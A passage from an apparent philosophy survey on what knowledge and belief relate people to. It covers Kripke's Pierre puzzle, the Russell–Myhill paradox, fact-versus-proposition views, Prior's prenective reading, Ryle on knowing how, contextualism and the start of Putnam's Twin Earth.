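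This last suggestion makes the theory more plausible but also invites an objection. We want to know why Lois laughs when someone suggests that Clark could be Superman, and her guises explain this, while the proposition does not. If speakers regularly use the report to convey the guise, and reject the report when the guise is wrong, they have some reason to count the guise as part of the report's meaning.

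### A tacit reference to the thinker's own idea

Crimmins and Perry (1989), in *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, keep Russell's kind of proposition as the object of belief, but hold that a belief report is also about something in the believer's head. They call this a notion, and a person uses it to keep track of an individual. Notions are particular things, as headaches are, so Ann's notion of Venus cannot also be Bob's.

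Their main example comes from Mark Twain. In *The Prince and the Pauper*, Miles Hendon rescues a boy in rags from a mob without realizing that the boy is Prince Edward. A reader might say both of these things:

- Miles did not believe that he was of royal blood.
- Miles believed that Edward Tudor was of royal blood.

Both seem true, although "he" and "Edward Tudor" refer to the same boy. Crimmins and Perry explain this by saying that Miles has two notions of Edward, one he has had since he heard of the prince's birth and one he formed when he saw the mob. Slightly simplified, they hold that a report "S believes that p", made about a notion *n*, is true if and only if S has a belief with the content that p in which *n* stands for the relevant individual. The reader's first remark is about the newer notion, and the second is about the older one.

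No word in either sentence refers to a notion. Crimmins and Perry compare such sentences to reports of the time. Suppose someone in Palo Alto, where it is morning, is on the phone to a friend in London, where it is evening. The friend takes "It's exactly 11 a.m." to be about Palo Alto and "It's exactly 8 p.m." to be about London. Changing the words changes which place she is talking about, although none of the words names a place. Changing "Hesperus" to "Phosphorus" in a report about Ann can likewise change which of her notions we are talking about. If we extend the theory to knowledge, claims 2 and 3 of Frege's puzzle are both true, and claim 5 is false because it leaves out the notions.

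The puzzle can arise without any names. In an example from Mark Richard, a man is talking on the phone to a woman and can also see her in a phone booth across the street, but he does not realize that she is the same woman. He sees a steamroller heading for the booth and waves at her, but says nothing about the danger over the phone. If he told her "I believe you are in danger", this would seem false. But suppose she says that the man watching her believes she is in danger, and he repeats, "The man watching you believes you are in danger." This seems true, even though he is that man. According to Crimmins and Perry, "I" and "you" direct attention to the notion of her connected with the phone call, while "the man watching you" directs it to the notion he formed by looking out of the window.

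They admit that the theory has drawbacks. They have no general method for working out which notion a report is about. Belief reports also have no simple logic, because even the step from "A believes that S" to "A believes that S" can fail if the conversation shifts between the two. It also no longer follows from "Ann knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus" and "Bob believes everything Ann knows" that Bob believes that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Bob may believe that Venus is Venus through a single notion, while the conclusion requires him to connect two.

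### Pierre

Kripke's puzzle tests all these theories. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about London, concludes that it is pretty, and says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translation. He never realizes that he is living in the city he calls "Londres". He rejects "London is pretty" and accepts "London is not pretty", but he still accepts "Londres est jolie".

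Two principles turn this story into a puzzle. According to the disquotational principle, a normal speaker who sincerely accepts a sentence on reflection believes what it expresses. According to the translation principle, any translation of a true sentence into another language is true in that language. This principle is weaker than the one Church's translation argument needed, which required translations to preserve meaning and not only truth. From Pierre's French we get "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie", and by translation "Pierre believes that London is pretty". From his English we get "Pierre believes that London is not pretty".

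Kripke finds every verdict on Pierre unacceptable. If we say that Pierre no longer believes that London is pretty, we imply that he has given up a belief, but he hasn't changed his mind. If we deny that he believes that London is not pretty, we treat him differently from neighbours who speak the way he does and know what he knows. An electric shock that erased his French past would make him exactly like them, but losing memories could hardly give him a new belief. If we deny both beliefs, we face both difficulties. If we accept both, we say that he contradicts himself, although he may be a brilliant logician and couldn't find his mistake by logic alone.

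The puzzle also has a stronger version, in which we contradict ourselves when we describe Pierre's beliefs. Suppose that a speaker who isn't hiding anything accepts a sentence if and only if he believes what it expresses. Then Pierre's refusal to accept "London is pretty" shows that he does not believe that London is pretty, while his acceptance of "Londres est jolie" shows that he does. We can construct the same puzzle for knowledge. Pierre might learn in France that Londres lies on a river, and later say in English that he has no idea whether London does.

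None of these arguments replaces one English name with another for the same thing. Kripke concludes that we were too quick to blame Mill for the problem of Hesperus and Phosphorus, since our ordinary ways of reporting belief create the same problem even without Mill's assumption.

Frege's followers would say that Pierre associates different properties with "London" and "Londres". Kripke answers that the properties could be the same. Pierre might identify both "Londres" and "London" as the capital of England, where the Queen lives in Buckingham Palace, having learned this once in French and once in English. He could still think there are two cities if he also thinks that "Angleterre" and "England" name two countries, each with its own palace. To rule this out, a Fregean would have to identify London by properties that we can describe without names, and Kripke sees no reason to think that ordinary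 speakers have such descriptions.

Coarse-grained propositions have trouble here too, because there is no possible world in which London is both pretty and not pretty. In *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, Lewis (1981) concludes that the case refutes a simple analysis of belief sentences. He thinks the analysis already had a problem, since it requires believers to know the essences of things.

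Salmon's theory allows Pierre to have both beliefs under different guises. It also explains why the stronger version fails, since refusing to accept a sentence shows only that a person withholds belief under one guise. But Salmon has to accept some strange results. Suppose Pierre said in France that if New York is pretty, so is Londres. He now believes that if New York is pretty, London is, and he believes that London is not pretty. He still can't conclude that New York is not pretty, because the inference would look like a fallacy to him. Salmon agrees that rational people normally believe the obvious consequences of their beliefs, but says they may not in cases like this.

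Crimmins and Perry hold that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true in a conversation about the stories he heard in France and false in one about his present home. Kripke had warned that describing all the facts in other terms is no solution if it leaves the original question unanswered. Their proposal seems to do more than that, because it explains why the question has no single answer until we know which notion the speaker means, just as "Is it raining?" has no answer until we know where.

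### What happens to the translation principle

Kripke calls it desperate to avoid the puzzle by refusing to translate "Londres" as "London", because this is a standard translation that students of French learn. We would also have to refuse to translate many ordinary nouns. If Pierre learned "lapin" from some animals in France and "rabbit" from others in England, and supposed that they were different species, we would have to stop translating "lapin" as "rabbit".

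The translation principle also gives odd results without the Pierre case. Hebrew has two names for Germany, "Ashkenaz" and "Germaniah", and English translators render both as "Germany". If we translate a true Hebrew sentence containing "Ashkenaz" into English and then back into Hebrew with "Germaniah", the principle implies that the result is true. This seems to prove that the two names are interchangeable even in reports of belief. Yet that seems to be false, because a Hebrew speaker could accept a sentence with one name and reject the same sentence with the other.

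But translation cannot be the whole problem, because Kripke gives a version of the puzzle with one language and one name. Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and accepts "Paderewski had musical talent". He later hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. Since he doubts that politicians are musical, he decides there were two men of that name and accepts "Paderewski had no musical talent". In fact the pianist and the prime minister were the same man. The disquotational principle alone now implies that Peter has contradictory beliefs.

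Kripke therefore rejects neither principle but doubts that we can rely on them in such cases. Crimmins and Perry reject both as general principles, because they hold that particular uses of a belief sentence, not the sentence itself, are true or false. Their theory allows a more limited principle, that a good translation preserves truth when both reports are about the same notion. That is enough for ordinary reports about French speakers, who usually have only one notion of London.

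### The Russell–Myhill paradox

Logic also limits how finely we can distinguish propositions, because distinguishing them too finely leads to a paradox. Russell found it in 1902, and John Myhill rediscovered it in 1958 in a system that Church had based on Frege's ideas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell-Myhill Paradox* derives it formally, and we can put the derivation in words as follows.

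1. For every class of propositions, there is a proposition that all the members of that class are true. Call it the summary of the class.
2. Different classes have different summaries, because a structured proposition about one class has different parts from a proposition about another.
3. Some summaries belong to the class they summarize. The proposition that all propositions are true is itself a proposition, so it belongs to the class of all propositions. Other summaries do not, such as the summary of the empty class, which has no members.
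4. Let *w* be the class of all summaries that don't belong to the class they summarize, and let *r* be the summary of *w*.
5. Suppose *r* belongs to *w*. Then *r* doesn't belong to the class it summarizes. By step 2 that class can only be *w*, so *r* does not belong to *w*.
6. Suppose instead that *r* does not belong to *w*. Then *r* is a summary that doesn't belong to the class it summarizes, so it does belong to *w*.

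Either way we get a contradiction. The underlying problem is that there are always more classes of propositions than propositions, by Cantor's theorem, which also raised a problem for sets of worlds. So there aren't enough propositions to give every class its own summary.

If propositions are sets of possible worlds, the paradox fails at step 2, because two different classes of propositions can have the same summary. One class might contain the proposition that the first switch is on and the proposition that the second switch is on, while another contains only the proposition that both are on. Each class has a summary that is true in exactly the worlds where both switches are on, so the summaries are the same proposition. But treating logically equivalent propositions as identical also led to the problem of logical omniscience.

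Frege blamed the paradox on Russell's notation, which he said confused sense with reference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the problem of numbers remains, since there seems to be a different Fregean thought for every class of thoughts. Giving up classes doesn't help, because Russell found a version of the paradox that uses properties instead.

Russell eventually solved this by dividing propositions into orders. A proposition about all propositions of one order belongs to a higher order, so the question whether *r* belongs to *w* doesn't arise. This lets us keep finely structured propositions, but it needs a justification besides avoiding the paradox. It also means that "everything Ann knows" can cover propositions of only some orders at a time. A similar restriction arose when logicians divided knowledge into levels to avoid the Knower paradox.

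### How finely to distinguish propositions

The three conceptions of propositions differ in what they count as the same thing known:

| Kind of proposition | "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's theorem | "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" | "Cicero was an orator", for two people who identify Cicero differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of possible worlds | Same | Same | Same |
| Russell's, as Salmon applies them to names | Different | Same | Same |
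| Frege's, with personal senses | Different | Different | Different |

Each finer distinction explains a kind of ignorance that the coarser view could not. But the more closely the parts of a proposition match the words a person uses, the more the proposition resembles a sentence, and treating sentences as the objects of knowledge made it hard to explain how Ann and Lucía could know the same thing. If propositions contain Frege's personal senses, even two English speakers may express different propositions with the same sentence.

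Making propositions as fine as sentences doesn't completely solve the puzzle either. "Paderewski had musical talent" is a single sentence, and Peter both accepts and rejects it. Crimmins and Perry think the same problem will arise with any abstract object we use to classify beliefs. A person can have two beliefs that are alike in the chosen respect, just as there can be two exactly similar drops of water. To tell such beliefs apart, we have to mention the particular ideas in that person's head, which nobody else can share.

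This is a good reason to keep those ideas out of the proposition. If we do, Ann and Bob can know the same thing even though their notions differ. But the proposition they share contains less than we might have hoped. When an astronomer tells Ann that Hesperus is Phosphorus, she learns something important about the sky, but on Salmon's view of names she already knew the proposition the astronomer expressed.

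## Whether we know propositions, facts or neither

Swapping one name for another inside a that-clause can turn a true report of knowledge into one that seems false. Swapping the whole clause for another phrase causes trouble too. If "that the bridge is closed" names a proposition, then "the proposition that the bridge is closed" ought to name the same one, and either phrase should do after an attitude verb. With "believes" this works, since "Ann believes the proposition that the bridge is closed" is stilted but true whenever "Ann believes that the bridge is closed" is true. With "knows" it doesn't:

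1. Ann knows that the bridge is closed.
2. Ann knows the proposition that the bridge is closed.
3. Ann knows the fact that the bridge is closed.

Sentence 2 either sounds wrong or suggests that Ann has come across a certain proposition before, perhaps in a philosophy class. Sentence 3 comes closer to sentence 1. Taken at face value, these sentences suggest that we believe propositions but know facts.

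### What the grammar shows

Other verbs behave the way "knows" does. Arthur Prior pointed out in 1963 that someone can fear that a dog will bark without fearing any proposition. Nebel (2019), in *Hopes, Fears, and Other Grammatical Scarecrows*, calls this Prior's puzzle and pairs it with one from Bede Rundle, who observed that "Sally hopes the proposition that Fido barks" is ungrammatical. In *Propositions and Attitudinal Objects* (2013), Moltmann finds that only a few verbs allow "that" to be replaced with "the proposition that", including "believe", "prove", "accept", "assume" and "assert", but not "think", "hope", "wish" or "claim".

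Replacing "that it was raining" with "the proposition that it was raining" also fails after "John thought", which weakens the argument that we know facts rather than propositions. If the failure showed that knowing is not a relation to propositions, it would show the same about thinking. But thinking could not be a relation to facts instead, since people often think things that are not facts, and "John thought the fact that it was raining" is just as bad.

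Jeffrey King argued in a 2002 paper on designating propositions that swapping a that-clause for a noun phrase fails because the verb changes meaning. "Fears" means being frightened of a thing when it comes before a noun phrase, but fearing that something is so when it comes before a that-clause. The clause and the noun phrase can therefore name the same proposition even though the two sentences differ in truth value. Felappi gave this kind of reply about the proposition named "Prop", and Williamson, in *A State of Mind*, likewise distinguishes knowing *p* from merely being acquainted with *p*.

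Other languages support King's explanation in the case of "knows". Djärv (2023), in *Knowing and Believing Things*, observes that if Mary believes the rumour that Lisa won, she believes that Lisa won. But Mary can know the rumour without knowing that Lisa won, because she may only have heard it. To say that someone knows a claim or a rumour, German speakers use *kennen*, the verb for knowing people, because *wissen* would be ungrammatical. Moss (2025), in *Knowledge-that Is Knowledge-of*, notes that in such languages "the fact that p" also goes with the verb for knowing people and places. Sentence 3 may therefore describe Ann's familiarity with a fact. If so, its sounding better than sentence 2 is weak evidence about the object of the knowledge that sentence 1 reports.

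Djärv derives both uses of "know" from one root that means, roughly, being acquainted with something, rather than giving the word two separate meanings. In "Mary knows that Lisa won", Mary is acquainted with a situation that no spoken word refers to. On Djärv's analysis, the two uses are close enough for the noun phrases to be relevant after all, and they support the view that we know something like facts.

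Nebel gives another reason for caution. "I am writing" becomes ungrammatical if we replace "I" with "Jake" because English verbs have to agree with their subjects, not because Jake and the speaker are different people. He thinks that "hopes that" is short for "hopes for that", and that the preposition is dropped because English does not allow one before "that". In Norwegian, the corresponding prepositions stay in place after adjectives such as "afraid". His explanation turns Rundle's puzzle into Prior's, since "Sally hopes for the proposition that Fido barks" is grammatical but means something else. His solution to Prior's puzzle is surprising, though no stranger than the data. He conjectures that the words "the proposition that Fido barks" do not denote a proposition in such sentences.

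Philosophers also disagree about whether "know the fact that" is acceptable English. Marc Moffett, in *Knowledge Attributions as Generic Sentences*, treats "x knew the fact that p" as good English, but Moltmann finds "John knows the fact that he lost the game" hardly acceptable.

### The case for facts

Zeno Vendler had other evidence besides sentence 3, and Giorgio Volpe reviews it in his chapter of *Eva Picardi on Language, Analysis and History* (Coliva, Leonardi and Moruzzi 2018). An indirect question can replace a that-clause after "know" and "tell", but not after "believe" and "say". We can say "Ann knows which bridge is closed", but "Ann believes which bridge is closed" is ungrammatical. Vendler inferred that the clauses after the two groups of verbs refer to different things. In 1993, Terence Parsons added that words suited to propositions sound odd when we use them to generalize about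 what follows a factive verb.

Richard Holton argued that verbs like "know", "realize" and "regret" relate people to facts rather than propositions. These verbs are factive, meaning that the clause after them must be true. English has many factive verbs but seems to have no verb that requires the clause after it to be false. We should expect this gap if factive verbs relate people to facts, because there are no "counter-facts" for the missing verbs to relate people to. If both kinds of verb related people to propositions, it would be harder to explain why we have only one kind.

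The simpler idea behind the grammar is that what Ann believes may or may not fit the facts, but what she knows is, as Vendler wrote, "the fact itself", not something that corresponds to it. This also explains why knowing is factive, since Ann can't know a fact that doesn't exist, just as she can't own a bicycle that doesn't exist. If the relational analysis takes propositions as the objects of knowledge, it has to add truth as a special requirement of the knowing relation.

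Volpe thinks this motive survives even if the grammatical arguments fail. He separates the claim that knowledge relates us to facts from any claim about what that-clauses refer to, which helps with an objection that goes back to Frank Ramsey. Suppose the bridge is open, and someone says "Bob knows that the bridge is closed". She has said something false. But if the that-clause were a name for a fact, it would name nothing, and it would be hard to explain how she had said anything. If the clause is not a name, the report can be false because there is no such fact for Bob to know.

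### Coming to know what one already believed

Suppose Ann hears a rumour on Monday that the bridge is closed and believes it without much reason. On Tuesday she drives to the river and sees the barrier. We would naturally say that she now knows what she had only believed before. But if belief relates her to a proposition and knowledge relates her to a fact, then what she knows on Tuesday is not what she believed on Monday. The same problem arises for the principle that a person believes whatever she knows, and for the inference about Ann and Bob.

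Moffett answers by comparing reports of knowledge with sentences about species. In "The lion has a mane", the subject is a kind of animal, but a kind has no hair. The sentence is true because of the individual lions that belong to the kind. In the same way, Moffett holds, "that the bridge is closed" denotes a proposition in both "Ann believes that the bridge is closed" and "Ann knows that the bridge is closed". Belief relates Ann to the proposition directly, while knowledge relates her to the fact that makes the proposition true. Slightly simplified, his rule is:

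"Ann knows that p" is true if and only if some fact makes the proposition that p true, and Ann knows that fact.

On the right, "knows" stands for a relation to facts, while on the left it takes a proposition as its grammatical object. The inference about Ann and Bob is now valid, with the variable ranging over propositions throughout. If Ann knows that the bridge is closed, that proposition is among the things she knows in the rule's sense, so Bob believes it. Ramsey's objection also fails, because if the proposition is false, no fact makes it true, and the report is false instead of empty.

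Moffett extends the comparison with lions. "The lion is asleep" is not a truth about the species even if every lion is asleep this afternoon, because some could easily have been awake. He proposes that a report of knowledge must likewise hold across nearby possible situations. This would explain why a justified belief that is true by luck is not knowledge.

Volpe's rule requires a suitable fact for everything a person can know, and it isn't clear that there are enough. Suppose someone tells Ann that the first or the third switch is on, without saying which. She knows this, but she doesn't know of either switch that it is on. So what she knows must be a separate fact, that one or the other is on. If we admit a fact for every "or" and "not", facts start to look like copies of the sentences we use to state them. Volpe sets such cases aside, and invites readers who doubt these facts to apply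 his account only to simple facts.

One can also accept that Ann knows facts and hold that facts are propositions. Frege wrote in 1918 that a fact is a thought that is true, and by a thought he meant a proposition. On this view, the proposition Ann believed on Monday was already a fact, although she didn't yet know it. Everything she knows is both a fact and something she can believe, so we don't have to choose between facts and propositions as the objects of knowledge.

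Two arguments are commonly made against identifying facts with true propositions. The first is that if the bridge had been open, the proposition that it is closed would still have existed and been false, but there would have been no such fact. This argument is weak. If the president had lost the election, she would still have existed without being president, and "fact" may similarly be a title that a proposition has only when it is true. The second argument is that facts have effects. The fact that the bridge was closed made Ann late, while a proposition, being abstract, can't delay anyone. Frege's followers can answer that the barrier delayed her, and that citing the fact explains her lateness without naming its cause. But if they are right, knowing a fact doesn't put Ann in touch with something in the world in the way Vendler wanted.

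Moss tries to keep both the worldly fact and the shared object. She holds that knowing that something is so is being familiar with a fact, much as one is familiar with a person or a city. We become familiar with a neighbourhood by walking around it attentively and forming a mental map. Propositions can represent facts, so we become familiar with a fact by forming a true belief. On this account, Ann's belief on Tuesday has the same object as her belief on Monday, but believing it is now a way of knowing the fact because she has seen the barrier. One fact can also correspond to several propositions. A person who overhears the news may know only that something bad is happening in Ukraine, and comes to know the same fact better when she learns that Russia has invaded. Moss can therefore allow degrees of familiarity with a fact, although one either knows that something is so or doesn't. Keith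 Hossack also thinks that knowledge is of facts, but denies that it has anything to do with familiarity. For "everything Ann knows" to include what Bob believes, Moss's account still needs something like Moffett's rule to get from the fact to the proposition.

### One fact under two descriptions

If facts are parts of the world, the problem of Lois Lane arises again. Superman is Clark Kent, so the fact that Superman can fly seems to be the fact that Clark Kent can fly, since each is the same man's having the same ability. If knowledge is simply a relation between Lois and this fact, then she knows that Clark Kent can fly if she knows that Superman can. Salmon accepts a similar consequence for belief in propositions, but Volpe wants to avoid it and considers several ways to do so.

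One option is to say that there are two facts, because facts are as finely divided as propositions. This view, which Volpe traces to G. E. Moore, preserves the ordinary verdict that Lois knows that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, but facts so finely divided hardly seem to be in the world. Hossack keeps a single fact and adds ways of presenting it. On his account, Lois knows that Superman can fly if and only if she has a mental state, such as a belief, with the content that Superman can fly, this content presents a fact, and she knows of the fact through that state. She has no such state with the content that Clark Kent can fly. Vendler said instead that people know facts in perspective. Someone may know that Onassis married Jacqueline Kennedy without knowing that he married the late president's widow, and another person may know the second without the first. Vendler thought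 we could neutrally describe what they share by saying that both know whom Onassis married. Volpe replies that no such phrase works for Lois, because it would have to describe something that she both knows and doesn't know.

His own proposal adds a contrast. In an example from Fred Dretske, someone says that Clyde *sold* his typewriter to Alex. To know this, she must be able to rule out that he lent it or gave it away. To know that Clyde sold his typewriter to *Alex*, she must be able to rule out that he sold it to someone else. Volpe concludes that knowing relates a person to a fact and to a range of alternatives. Write *f* for the fact that this man can fly. Then:

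- K(Lois, *f*, that Superman can only walk and run) holds.
- K(Lois, *f*, that Clark Kent can only walk and run) does not hold.

Her evidence rules out the alternative that Superman can only walk and run, but not the alternative that Clark Kent can only walk and run. This requires the two alternatives to be different, but since Superman is Clark Kent, there is just one way for the world to be in which he can only walk and run. Volpe therefore distinguishes alternatives more finely than situations in the world, and he allows that alternatives may be propositions.

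So the fine distinctions that he keeps out of the known fact return in the contrast, and the inference needs them too. Suppose Bob knows that Clark Kent can fly, and Lois knows every fact Bob knows, each relative to some contrast or other. If "everything" ranges over facts alone, then Lois knows everything Bob knows, but she doesn't know that Clark Kent can fly. The inference is valid only if "everything" ranges over facts paired with contrasts. Such a pair fills much of the role we wanted a proposition to fill, but Bob could not believe it if only knowledge involves a contrast.

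### Russell's theory without a single object

Bertrand Russell gave up propositions partly because of false beliefs, such as Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio. Between 1910 and 1913, he proposed that Othello is related not to one thing but to several, all of which exist:

Believes(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio)

The belief is true if Desdemona, loving and Cassio are combined in the world in the right way, and false if they are not. Russell treated perception, by contrast, as a relation to a single thing. When Ann sees that the barrier is down, she is related to the barrier's being down, which could not be there to see if the barrier were up. His theory gives perceptual knowledge a fact as its object and gives judgement no single object, so it separates knowing from believing even more sharply than Vendler's does.

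Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio involves the same items as the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona, and Russell said that the believing relation puts them in one order or the other. But loving is only one of the items, and because Othello's belief is false, loving doesn't actually connect Desdemona with Cassio. The theory therefore has to explain why loving plays the part of a relation in what he believes. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected in 1913 that a correct theory must show why nobody can judge nonsense, and Russell abandoned the book he was writing. Nothing in Russell's list of items stops Othello from being related to them with loving and Desdemona exchanged, and then he would believe that loving Desdemonas Cassio. Russell could forbid such combinations, but a rule about which items go together seems to presuppose what the theory was meant to explain, which is how they form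 something one can believe.

The inference about Ann and Bob raises a further problem for Russell's theory. Crawford objects to Jubien's similar proposal on the grounds that a list of items loses the way they go together, and this objection applies here too. On Russell's theory, the number of items also varies. Believing that the bridge is closed relates Bob to two things, the bridge and being closed, while believing that Desdemona loves Cassio relates him to three. "Everything Ann knows" would need one variable that stands sometimes for two items and sometimes for three, and there would be a different believing relation for each number. Moltmann once defended an analysis in Russell's style. In *Objects and Attitudes* (2024), she explains that she gave it up partly because it had problems like those of structured propositions, and partly because some of its linguistic support turned out to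 be mistaken.

### Prior and Trueman on "knows that"

Prior thought that philosophers had divided the sentence in the wrong place. We usually divide "Ann knows that the bridge is closed" into "Ann", "knows" and "that the bridge is closed". Prior moved the word "that":

Ann / knows that / the bridge is closed

The expression "… knows that …" takes a name on the left, like the predicate "is tall", and a sentence on the right, like the connective "and". Nothing in "Ann knows that the bridge is closed" names a proposition or a fact, so the sentence doesn't relate Ann to either. False belief doesn't need an object either. Prior's puzzle disappears, because "the proposition that the bridge is closed" is a noun phrase and can't fill a gap meant for a sentence.

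Robert Trueman has recently defended this reading, which he calls the prenective view, with an argument based on Wittgenstein's objection to Russell. If "that Sharon is funny" names an object, then the gap it fills should, roughly speaking, accept the name of any object, including a table. We then have to explain why nobody can believe a table. On Prior's reading, only a sentence can fill the gap, so we don't have to rule out believing a table.

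The inference about Ann and Bob remains valid if its variable takes the place of a sentence, as in the alternative that Nicolai and Stern describe. "For every *p*, if Ann knows that *p*, then *p*" then states factivity without using the word "true". Quine objected that a variable must range over objects, so *p* would have to range over propositions after all. Prior denied this. If Bob is kind and Ann is not, then Bob is something that Ann is not, and we can say so without supposing that "something" ranges over an object, kindness. The main dispute is whether such quantifiers make sense in their own right, and someone who can't understand them without thinking of propositions will not be persuaded.

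English grammar also poses a problem for Prior. In "What Ann knows is that the bridge is closed" and "That the bridge is closed surprised Bob", "that" stays with the clause, not the verb. Volpe calls it reasonably uncontroversial that that-clauses are grammatical units. Prior can answer that he was describing the logic of these sentences, and he can rephrase many of them. "Ann knows something that surprised Bob" becomes "For some *p*, Ann knows that *p*, and it surprised Bob that *p*". Felappi's example of Olga, who imagined something Gabriel never thought about, is harder to rephrase because the noun phrase after "about" has no ready-made equivalent containing a sentence. Still, of the accounts without a single object, Prior's is the only one on which the original inference is valid with only the kind of variable changed.

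### Moltmann on states with content

Moltmann replaces propositions with what she calls attitudinal objects, which are things we talk about every day, such as John's claim that it will rain, Ann's belief that the bridge is closed or Mary's hope that it will open. Each belongs to a particular person and has its own content, so a claim can be true and a hope can come true. They are not acts, because a claim can be false, but it makes no sense to call the act of claiming false.

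*Truthmaking, Satisfaction, and the Force-Content Distinction* (Moltmann 2021) analyses "John claims that it will rain" as meaning, roughly, that John makes a claim that it will rain. The clause "that it will rain" describes the claim, as "red" describes the coat in "Ann has a red coat". It describes the claim by specifying which situations would make it true and which would make it false. On this account, too, the report doesn't relate John to a proposition.

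Her evidence is that we can't freely describe different attitudes as having the same content. "John hoped what Mary claimed" and "John promised what Mary suspected" both sound wrong, although they should sound fine if hoping, claiming, promising and suspecting all had propositions as their objects. She concludes that two people can make the same kind of claim or have the same kind of hope, but that a claim and a hope are normally different kinds of thing. She allows exceptions such as "John knows what Mary only suspects", where the contrast between the verbs helps make the sentence acceptable.

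"Bob believes everything Ann knows" is a harder case for Moltmann, since it crosses from one attitude to another and sounds natural. If "everything" ranged over kinds of knowledge, Bob could not have beliefs of those kinds. She could read the sentence as saying that for each thing Ann knows, Bob has a belief with the same content. On this reading, if Ann knows that the bridge is closed, it follows that Bob believes that it is closed. But the reading requires that knowledge and belief can have the same content. A propositionalist can then introduce propositions as what states with the same content have in common, and Moltmann may reply, as the sententialist did about matching sentences, that the extra objects are unnecessary.

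She no longer holds that every that-clause works this way. In her 2024 book, she holds that some that-clauses refer to things, including facts, so her account allows for reports that relate people to facts.

### Knowing how

All these accounts concern knowing that something is so. Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something is different and does not consist in knowing truths. His best-known argument is a regress:

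1. Suppose that doing anything skilfully requires first considering a proposition about how to do it.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something one can do well or badly.
3. So to do it well, one must first consider another proposition, and so on without end.

People do act skilfully, so Ryle concluded that step 1 is false and that knowing how to swim consists in being able to swim and being disposed to swim well.

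Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that the conclusion doesn't follow. Ann can use her knowledge that the door opens inwards by pulling it as she leaves the room, without first considering any proposition. Her knowledge of how to swim can likewise be knowledge that something is so, which she uses without thinking about it. On their account, Ann knows how to swim if and only if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. They also deny that knowing how requires ability. A ski instructor may know how to perform a stunt that she can't do herself, and a pianist who loses her arms doesn't thereby forget how to play.

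But Bob can watch Ann in the pool, point, and truly say "That is a way for me to swim", yet sink when he tries it. Stanley and Williamson answer that he knows the proposition but doesn't think of the way of swimming in a practical manner. Critics suspect that thinking of it in a practical manner is just having the ability Ryle described. The answer also shows why Stanley's propositions have to include ways of thinking. A coarse-grained proposition, or one that contains only things and their properties, would not distinguish Ann from Bob.

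If Ryle is right that knowing how to do something is not knowing a proposition, then not all knowledge has a proposition as its object. If Ann knows how to swim and Bob knows everything Ann knows, it seems to follow that Bob knows how to swim, which suggests that "everything" covers both knowing how and knowing propositions. But nobody can "believe how to swim", so if Bob merely believes everything Ann knows, he might still be unable to swim. This difference gives Ryle's followers little support, because nobody can "believe where the bridge is" either, and knowing where the bridge is looks like knowing that it is in a certain place.

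## Physically identical thinkers who know different things

Two thinkers whose bodies and brains match atom for atom can know different things. Suppose Ann knows that the bridge is closed. If workers had reopened it a minute ago, out of her sight, she would be physically just as she is now, and her brain would hold the same traces of what she has learned. But she wouldn't know that the bridge is closed, because it would be open.

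Philosophers discuss such cases in terms of supervenience. According to *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, states of one type supervene on states of another, roughly, if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. Write I(*a*) for the total internal physical state of a thinker *a*. Knowledge supervenes on internal states if and only if, for any thinkers *a* and *b* and any proposition *p*:

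if I(*a*) = I(*b*), then K(*a*, *p*) ↔ K(*b*, *p*)

The bridge example refutes this, since people can know only what is true. It leaves open whether duplicates can differ in what they believe, or in what they know when their beliefs are equally true.

### How much the duplicates share

In some cases the thinkers' immediate surroundings differ, but in others even those are alike. Williamson imagines a well-informed citizen who hasn't yet heard that Abraham Lincoln has just died from an assassin's bullet. A moment ago the citizen knew that Lincoln was President. Now he doesn't, because Lincoln is no longer President, but nothing has changed in the citizen or in anything he can see or hear.

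We can also imagine that the whole physical world and its history are the same. The bridges, the notices and the causes of Ann's beliefs would then be the same too. Any difference in what she knows would have to come from something non-physical, or from something other than the facts about her.

Contextualists hold that the truth of a report of knowledge depends partly on the standards of whoever makes it. Suppose the bridge is closed, and Ann's only evidence is a notice she read yesterday. Bob, who is planning a walk, says "Ann knows that the bridge is closed". An ambulance dispatcher, who would have to send a patient the long way round, says "Ann doesn't know that, because they might have reopened it overnight". According to contextualists, both may be speaking truly. In David Lewis's version, from 1996, a person knows *p* if her evidence rules out every possibility in which *p* is false,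 except those that the speaker may properly ignore. If E is the set of worlds her evidence leaves open and R is the set of worlds the speaker may not ignore, then:

"Ann knows *p*" is true as the speaker uses it if and only if E ∩ R ⊆ *p*

Here E ∩ R contains the worlds in both sets. The dispatcher's R includes worlds in which the bridge reopened overnight, and Bob's does not. The actual world always belongs to R, so knowing is still factive.

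Contextualism implies that Ann, in the same state, can count as knowing something in one conversation and not in another, so the inference from "Bob believes everything Ann knows" is valid only if the standards stay the same throughout. It doesn't imply that Ann's duplicate in a physically identical world knows something different, because that world would contain the same speakers with the same standards. The main difficulty for contextualism is that Bob and the dispatcher seem to disagree about Ann. On the contextualist's view, they don't contradict each other, just as Ann and Bob don't when she says "I am a doctor" and he says "I am not a doctor".

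Differences in knowledge between physical duplicates have two sources, if we set aside speakers' standards and duplicates within one world who differ only in who and where they are. If Ann knows *p*, she is in an internal state with *p* as its content, and *p* is true and suitably connected with her believing it. Her duplicate is in the same internal state, but that state may have a different content, or it may have the same content while *p* is false or not suitably connected with the duplicate's believing it.

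### Twin Earth

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) identified two assumptions in traditional theories of meaning and argued that no notion of meaning satisfies both. The first is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines which things it applies to.

His best-known example, which also appears in Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, concerns a distant planet called Twin Earth. It is almost exactly like Earth, and people there even speak English, but the liquid in its lakes is not H₂O. It is a different compound, XYZ for short, that tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar₁ lives on Earth at that time, and his duplicate Oscar₂ lives on Twin Earth. If we extend Putnam's argument from words to beliefs, it runs:

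1. Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ are in the same internal state.
2. People on each planet use "water" for whatever is the same liquid as the samples around them.
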